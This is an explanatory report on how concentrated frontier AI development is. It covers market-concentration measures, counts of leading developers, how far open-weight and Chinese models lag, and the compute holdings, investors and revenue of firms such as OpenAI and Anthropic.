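# Why a few companies build the most capable AI models, and how that shapes AI risk

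## What is concentrated, and how concentration is measured

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A small number of companies train these models, and many other firms build products on them. Economists study this arrangement because they are interested in matters such as prices and barriers to new firms. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry that one flaw might appear in many systems at once, that rival companies might skimp on safety to keep up with each other, or that a company with a long enough lead might gain power that nobody could check. Each worry depends on a different fact about the industry, so "AI is concentrated" can be true in one sense and false in another.

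### How companies make a general model

Work on such a model begins with pre-training. The developer takes a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and runs it over a vast collection of text, changing the parameters slightly each time the network predicts wrongly. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe how BERT, an early language model, learned by filling in words its makers had removed from sentences. The original text already contains the right answers, so the developer can train on far more data than people could label by hand.

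The developer or a customer can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one kind of work. People have usually labelled these examples (Vipra and Korinek, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, 2023). Sometimes a user can skip the further training. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task from a written instruction alone, an ability its makers had neither specifically trained for nor expected.

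Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term *foundation model* for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common basis for other models and products. A foundation model is the *base model* of any product built on it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development, and pre-training is the stage that generally needs large amounts of computing power and data. A *frontier developer* is an organisation that itself trains models at or near the highest general capability of the day. A firm that fine-tunes another developer's model to read hospital records makes an AI product but is not a frontier developer.

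The usual measure of the effort's size is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The count is a total for the whole of training, not a number per second. It rises with the amount of text and with the number of parameters, because a model with more parameters does more arithmetic on each piece of text. A figure that covers only pre-training can mislead. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news summary of the same international review, improvements increasingly come from post-training, the refinement that follows the main run.

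Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. Anyone can download a published, or *open-weight*, model, run it and fine-tune it. Publication is hard to reverse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) urges developers to settle their design and training choices before release, because afterwards they cannot revise those choices and have only a limited ability to trace the versions that spread.

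The AI economy could take two quite different forms. In one, a hospital's scan reader, a bank's fraud detector and a translation service are separate systems that different teams train, each on its own data for its own task. Eric Drexler described an advanced version of this in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In the other, all three products are adaptations of a few general models, so their makers share a supplier and perhaps its mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues already saw this in language processing in 2021, when almost all the leading models were adaptations of a handful such as BERT and T5, and any flaw in a base model passed to whatever people built on it.

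### Concentration ratios and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest firms, often the top four. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales, their four-firm ratio is 100 percent. It would also be 100 percent if the shares were 85, 5, 5 and 5, even though one company would then make most of the sales.

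The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, tells the two apart. Take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The first market gives 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The second gives 7,225 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 7,300. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a pure monopoly gives the maximum, 10,000. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the company with 40 percent of sales in the first market accounts for more than half of the 3,000 points. *Concentration and Market Shares*, a section of older US merger guidelines, points out that the index also has the advantage of covering firms outside the top four, which the ratio ignores. When all the firms are equal, the index is 10,000 divided by the number of firms. Dividing 10,000 by any index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is about 3.3 for a score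 of 3,000.

US antitrust agencies use the index when they review mergers. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If all firms are the same size, a market needs at least six to stay below that threshold, since five give an HHI of 2,000 and six give 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². If the 20 percent and 10 percent firms in the first market merged, the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400. The threshold is a screen for mergers, and it is not illegal for a market to be above it.

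Older writing may use a different threshold for "highly concentrated". The agencies set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, as an earlier Justice Department page records, and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. An article from 2015 would therefore call a market with a score of 2,200 "moderately concentrated", although the same score counts as "highly concentrated" today. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law-firm review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

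For AI models, deciding what to measure each company's share of is harder than calculating concentration from those shares. Vipra and Korinek used estimated visits to chatbot websites in July 2023 and, separately, the valuations of the leading companies. Website visits leave out businesses whose own software sends requests directly to a model, and valuations reflect expected future sales more than current ones. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, acknowledges that market share figures are difficult to obtain. When shares are hard to measure, the US guidelines allow the agencies to count the significant competitors instead.

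Both measures also describe a market at a single moment and leave out *contestability*, which is how easily a new firm can enter it and displace the leaders. The OECD treats contestability as more important than concentration, and its description of the model market shows how the two differ. It calls that market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it, but finds that models stay among the best offers on quality and price for only a few months.

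### The layers of the industry

An HHI for "the AI industry" would mean very little, because the industry is a chain of markets. The chain starts with chips. Cloud companies fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train foundation models, and application companies turn the models into products for customers such as schools and banks. The OECD adds data as a separate layer, since some companies hold data that their rivals cannot get.

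Some layers are far more concentrated than others. The OECD, citing Gambacorta and Shreeti, puts Nvidia's 2023 share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for AI, at 90 percent. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the index. The three largest cloud providers together held 74 percent of the global cloud market in the same year. They would add the fewest points if their shares were equal, and even then the total would be about 1,825, just above the US line. These shares are three years old, and the cloud figure covers ordinary business computing as well as AI, so they show the contrast between layers better than they show the current state of either market.

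How concentrated the model layer is depends on the level of capability considered. Vipra and Korinek found significant concentration among producers of the most advanced models in 2023, but a dynamic, competitive market for slightly less capable models, many of them open-weight.

Applications can look even less concentrated, but the HHI can be a badly misleading guide to the risk of shared flaws. If fifty tutoring apps each have 2 percent of the market, the HHI is 200 whether or not all fifty run on one company's model.

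Some companies also operate in more than one layer. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and sells cloud computing. By 2023 it had also invested significant money in Anthropic, a rival developer. The OECD is concerned that such a company can favour its own products, bundle them with older ones and make it difficult for customers to leave. A separate concentration index for each layer would not measure any of this.

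### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Market shares matter for prices, but four other quantities usually matter more for catastrophic risk. People often call all four "concentration".

The number of frontier developers is the number of organisations that train models at or near the highest capability. This number depends on how "near" is defined. It might be three if "near" means within three months of the best model, or ten if it means within a year. Writers also use "frontier" in different senses. The OECD's "AI Economic Frontier" is the best performance available at each price, so it can include a cheap model of middling ability.

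*Lead time* is the number of months between the best developer reaching some level of capability and a given follower reaching the same level. Today's lead is always an estimate, because the follower has not caught up yet. A lead time is meaningful only if the follower is specified. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That figure helps in assessing misuse by people who download models, but the best company's lead over the second-best could still have been a week or most of a year.

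Worries that one flaw could appear everywhere stem from the share of deployed systems built on the same base models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of whether shared data and models make AI systems fail the same people, attributes this sharing to the cost of training, which is so high that a developer has to get a model reused many times to justify it. One could compute an HHI here too, with base models in place of firms and deployed systems in place of sales. The result could differ greatly from the HHI for revenue, since many products can be built on an open-weight model that earns its developer nothing.

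Finally, there can be a gap between a developer's internal and released models, because companies can use a model in-house before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This practice is known as *internal deployment*. A model that nobody outside the company can buy has no market share and doesn't appear in sales figures. A company may also give only a few favoured customers access to a model. The OECD lists such selective access to the most capable models as a risk to competition.

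An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. In year one, three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make every frontier model, and 1,000 AI products run on them: 400 on Alder's model and 300 on each of the other two. The developers charge the same fee for every product, so their revenue follows the same split. By year three, another three developers have caught up. Cedar has published its model's weights, and 700 of the 1,000 products run on that free model, with 60 on each of the other five developers' models. Alder now keeps its best model for its own researchers.

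| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | 6 |
| Alder's lead over the next developer, released models only | 4 months | 1 month |
| Products on the most-used base model | 40% | 70% |
| Gap between Alder's internal and released models | 1 month | 8 months |
| HHI by developers' revenue | 3,400 | 2,000 |
| HHI by products on each base model | 3,400 | 5,080 |

An antitrust lawyer could fairly call year three an improvement. There are twice as many developers, the lead has shrunk to a month, and the revenue index has fallen by 1,400 points, though it is still above 1,800. But a flaw in Cedar's model would now reach 700 products, whereas a flaw in any single base model in year one would have reached at most 400. And although Alder's published position has weakened, its true position has strengthened. If its rivals aren't also holding back better models, the nearest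 was five months behind Alder's internal model in year one and is nine months behind in year three.

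## How many organisations train the most capable models

Counts of the organisations at the AI frontier range from one or two to 47. The OECD reached 47 by counting every developer of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding. Records from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI models, show only one or two developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single model. Other counts are based on model performance. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) used a public leaderboard and found that 14 companies had models that outperformed the model that had led the field a year earlier.

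| What an organisation must have done | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with over 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| Trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 or 2 | mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| Used over a tenth of the compute of the largest training run | 5 | mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| Developed a language model for cognitive tasks | 47 | April 2026 | OECD |
| Offered the cheapest model at some level of quality | 8 | April 2026 | OECD |
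| Beaten the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard | 14 | September 2024 | Korinek and Vipra |
| Held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at any time since March 2023 | 3 | 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Matched the top score of three months earlier | 2 | 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Matched the top score of six months earlier | 5 | 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Matched the top score of a year earlier | 10 | 1 September 2026 | Epoch AI |

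Epoch AI publishes lists of models and not totals of organisations, so the numbers in its rows come from adding up those lists.

### Counts by training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) training operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models above it. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, the American start-up Inflection and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) had trained two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia one each.

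Twelve is probably too high a count of the developers still competing at the time. A developer stays on the list even after it stops competing. Inflection arguably stopped in March 2024, when, as Korinek and Vipra describe, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Inflection, Aramco and Huawei also qualify only through models that Epoch AI puts within about 10 percent of the threshold. However, Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

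Very few organisations have trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also be above the threshold, but Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative and gives a likely range that starts at half the threshold. Grok-3 had the largest known training run of its day, but it was not the most capable model. On Epoch AI's capability index, it scored below o1, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

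A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful for identifying the most capable models each year, because more models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The same analysis counts models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a threshold that rises as the largest run grows. Historically the median has been three such models a year, and the main projection for 2030 is 11. On the mid-2025 list, this threshold is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the models with estimates above it come from five organisations: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. (Meta's entry, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training.) The models without an Epoch AI estimate all belong to OpenAI or Google, so including them would not add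 a sixth organisation.

All of this depends on estimates of varying quality. If a developer discloses the size of a model and of its training data, compute is easy to estimate, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers can also multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip performs per second and by the length of the run, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.

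For many closed models neither route is available, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from performance. For each benchmark (a standard test for AI models), it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of known models one at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for one model, DeepSeek-V2. An error of average size could put Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵, below the line, but Anthropic would still be counted because of its later models.

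The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem at length before they answer, so a high score no longer implies a large training run. Epoch AI used its judgement to put o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the list, reasoning that their base models were probably large and that their developers had enough chips.

By 2026 nearly all leading models reason in this way, and compute estimates are scarce. The compute counts therefore describe mid-2025 reasonably well but are a poor guide to the present. Epoch AI's study of which models have led its index uses data up to June 2026, and the data include no compute estimate for any closed model that took the lead that year. The 2026 models with an estimate are mostly open-weight. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, but scores far higher on the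 index than GPT-4, which used about twice as much compute. A count based on that threshold would exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro while including much weaker models from 2023.

### The OECD's price-and-quality frontier

The OECD looks at which models are on sale, which avoids the problem of secret training runs. It counted nine developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models grew faster, from 22 to 453, so the average developer went from offering two or three models to almost ten. The count is good evidence that many organisations can make a usable language model, but the OECD's definition doesn't require a model to be near the best.

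The OECD's narrower count takes quality into account. The OECD rates each model's quality with a weighted index of common benchmarks and records the price per token that customers pay to use the model over the cloud. Each month, the models that are cheapest at their level of quality make up the AI Economic Frontier. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight.

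Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10, model B scores 59 and costs $12, and model C scores 40 and costs $1. A is on the line because no model is better, and C is on it because no model that cheap is as good. B is off it because A is both better and cheaper. That makes sense for a customer, but B's developer is almost level with the leader in capability and C's is far behind. For questions about who could build a dangerous model, the count therefore wrongly includes C's developer and leaves out B's. The rise from two to eight is evidence of competition for customers, but it isn't enough by itself to establish that more developers have reached the top.

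### Who has held the record

A ranking by capability alone is better for that. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to infer how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of many models. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

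As of 1 September 2026, 18 models had held the highest score in Epoch AI's data since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI trained 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. xAI's Grok 4 fell 0.6 points short of the record in July 2025.

Models no longer lead for long. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but Epoch AI found that the 17 leaders after it, up to June 2026, had lasted a median of about seven weeks. The median is still seven weeks if the series is extended to 1 September, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took the lead on 9 June, had by then held it for twelve weeks.

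The OECD reasonably treats this kind of turnover as a sign that leadership is highly contested, but the new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. In eight of the 17 successions since GPT-4, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held the record for about 80 percent of the days in that period, Anthropic for 16 percent and Google for 3 percent. Excluding GPT-4's long first year, OpenAI's share is still 73 percent. Its rivals have taken the lead five times. Four of those leads had ended by September 2026, and each time OpenAI regained first place within three months.

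Some of these changes are too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, even if it is well within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus took the record from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of several points on either side. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new data. In the earlier dataset Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September it was slightly ahead. Counting only clear wins would lengthen the time a model typically holds the record, but it could hardly add a fourth company to those that have held it.

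A developer a few weeks behind the leader might matter just as much for safety, so the last three rows of the table show which organisations had matched an earlier record by 1 September 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model as good as the best from three months earlier. Google, Alibaba and Moonshot (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) also qualify if the standard is the best model from six months earlier. If it is the best from a year earlier, GPT-5, then xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the American start-up Thinking Machines qualify too.

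The count of five companies within six months is sensitive to small differences in score. xAI missed the cutoff by less than a tenth of a point, and DeepSeek and Meta missed it by about one point, so a count of eight would be nearly as defensible. Either way, two companies are at the front, a larger group is around half a year behind, and about ten are within a year. All ten are American or Chinese. Mistral's best model, released in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 had 16 months earlier.

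### Entry after GPT-4

When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a significant technical lead and OpenAI had most of the market. A year later, they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 and described the industry as fiercely competitive. The best models had also improved over that year, so the count doesn't show how many of the 14 companies had reached the frontier.

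Their measure was the LMSYS leaderboard, on which users compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The ratings work like those in chess. If one model is rated Δ points above another, its chance of winning a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The top five companies' best models had similar ratings, from 1316 for OpenAI's to 1266 for Meta's, and OpenAI's would have beaten Meta's in only 57 percent of comparisons. The original GPT-4 was rated 1186. OpenAI's newest model would have beaten it in about 68 percent of comparisons, and Meta's best model was rated 80 points above it. The other nine of the 14 companies had also passed the original GPT-4's rating, but their models were rated below those of the top five.

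The number also depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, only five organisations had beaten GPT-4's score by the same date: OpenAI itself, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The index covers fewer companies, so five is probably too low, but the difference suggests that several of the 14 had won over users without doing much better on harder tests.

The record that other developers were trying to match had also been rising unusually slowly. It did not change during GPT-4's year at the top, and by June 2024 it had risen by less than four points. On 12 September 2024, the day Korinek and Vipra took their leaderboard figures, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and the record rose by 6.6 points, the largest single increase in the series. It has since risen by about 14 points a year.

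Still, some of the entry was real. xAI was founded in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 ranked third on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough can reach the frontier, though very few can spend that much. Over the year as a whole, I think one leader was joined by about four serious rivals, with a growing number of other developers behind them.

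### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Much of that group now consists of Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

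The four-month estimate may be too low. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is almost seven months of progress. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, their scores overstate how capable their models are.

The Chinese lag can be calculated from Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best Chinese model up to 1 September, on 16 July 2026. OpenAI had first reached that level on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind. The Chinese models that set national records earlier in 2026 were about four and a half to eight months behind when released. The lag also grows between releases. By 1 September, almost six months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro reached Kimi K3's level, and no Chinese model had scored higher.

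The estimated Chinese lag is longer than the open-weight one, even though the best open-weight models are Chinese. The difference must come from the method, because a country can't be further behind than its own best open model. If anything, the true Chinese lag is the shorter of the two, since some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which customers can use only through Alibaba's service, beat every open-weight model when it came out in May. In general capability, both Chinese and open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months.

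Estimates of the lag are similar or somewhat longer for cyber capability, meaning skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on short, narrow tasks, but only matched one from seven months earlier on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack through a long series of steps. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Z.ai is Chinese, so the Chinese lag on these cyber tests is at most that long, and could be shorter if a closed Chinese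 model does better.

AISI's results suggest why the cyber lag is longer than the general lag, though none of these sources fully explains the difference. On narrow tasks the cyber lag is four months, the same as Epoch AI's general figure. It is longer only when a model has to keep an attack going over many steps. If open-weight developers do tune for popular benchmarks, that would help them less on a long simulated attack than on the tests that make up most of a general index.

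The best closed models also improved abruptly in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. After such a jump, a developer only a few months behind can have a much less capable model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but that it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

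## Who holds the computing power, the revenue and the customers

A developer that is four months behind can catch up only if it can get enough chips and pay for them. The distribution of chips and money therefore gives some idea of who could be at the frontier in a year or two, which a ranking of today's models can't do.

### Five developers' share of the world's AI chips

Developers use their chips for experiments, training and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures all of this capacity in H100-equivalents. To calculate these, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip that Google designs, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

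Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for the H100-equivalents running worldwide at the time.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
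| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from other evidence. Its estimate for OpenAI is one of the better supported. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that power. It checked this against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and, assuming plausible rental prices, got a broadly similar answer. But if OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and the rest of the building, the true number of chips could be up to 30 percent lower than estimated.

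Epoch AI calculates the intervals with Monte Carlo models. A computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90 percent of the results fall inside the interval.

The evidence for the other developers is patchier. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, its closest rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but also use them for other work, such as choosing which adverts to show, so Epoch AI has to estimate how many go to their frontier labs. Epoch AI can't tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. The dataset doesn't cover Chinese developers yet.

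Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The later medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million running worldwide if chips start running about three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had 51 percent. "Under half" is probably right, but it depends on how quickly data centres install their chips. Other likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and makers of AI for video, biology and robotics.

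OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Google owned four to five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business. If Google gave all of its chips to Google DeepMind, the lab would have more than twice as much compute as OpenAI, but Google would have to let down its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

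### If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the world

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates in what it calls a naive illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute, theirs quadruples every year and the world's triples. Their compute then grows 33 percent faster than the world's, so their share after *t* years is

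share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

That comes to a share of 27 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 84 percent after five, and the share doubles in 2.4 years. Epoch AI rounds the doubling time to 2.5 years and the five-year share to about 80 percent.

The formula puts the two companies' share above 100 percent during the sixth year, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then. The result also depends heavily on the gap between those rates. If the companies' compute grew only 10 percent faster than the world's, their share would take about seven years to double. The starting share of 20 percent is also the top of Epoch AI's range of 15 to 20 percent.

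Spending in 2026 fits the first step of the illustration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Some of that money went on higher prices, since hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 percent by May. Later steps are much less certain. Other companies hold much of the remaining capacity on long contracts, and once the two leaders can rent no more existing chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling each year, worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double annually, from a level already approaching $1 trillion a year.

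### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Nvidia dominates the GPU market, but some AI developers depend on it less than others. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). This gives Anthropic some protection if Nvidia raises prices or runs short of chips. However, Amazon and Google also sell AI models, so Anthropic now depends more on two of its competitors.

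Anthropic's relationships with these companies became much clearer in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion from Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It owes Microsoft another $44.9 billion on similar terms. In late 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia were also preparing to invest a combined $15 billion or more, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025).

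Critics call these "circular deals" because a supplier invests cash that comes back to it as payment for computing. They are partly right, but Amazon and Google had invested less than a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to pay them. The $35 billion more that they have conditionally pledged would raise that to only about a third. Anthropic will have to get most of the money elsewhere, mainly from its customers.

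The investments also give investors less formal control than their size might suggest. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Amazon and Google hold such shares. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote through a special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

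The cloud companies have more practical leverage as sellers. Businesses can buy Anthropic's Claude models through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

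AI companies also rent computing power directly from rivals. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone had about half the computing power xAI had been using at the end of 2025, and a quarter as much as Anthropic had. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. By October its deals with SpaceX, xAI's parent, were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Fortune, as cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

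xAI was not giving up on its own models. It planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, far more than it was renting out. Still, the deal is a reason to be careful with compute shares as a forecast of who will lead. A developer with a popular model can rent capacity from a rival whose models are selling less well, and the ranking can change in months without anyone building a new data centre.

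Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will supply the land, power and data-centre operations, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself. Anthropic would then depend less on the cloud companies, but it would still depend on Google's chip designs because its planned capacity includes many TPUs. The plan also makes lenders more important. In some deals, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Anthropic told investors that if such financing became unavailable, capacity it had contracted for might arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

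### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue

Anthropic's prospectus also gave more reliable figures for a frontier developer's revenue, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to publish audited annual accounts. Quarterly figures usually get a lighter check. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about $33 billion.

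OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so most of its recent figures come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion (company filing) | about $6.7 billion (implied by an unnamed source's growth rate) |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.57 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
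| Annualised revenue, end of September | $71 billion (company filing) | close to $50 billion (finance chief, on the record) |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion, 31 October (company filing) | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) |

Anthropic's recent figures come from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its loss from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's annualised figures come from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

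Annualised revenue, or "run rate", is a projection that companies typically make by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains. When a business is growing quickly, the figure is well above actual sales. OpenAI's figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

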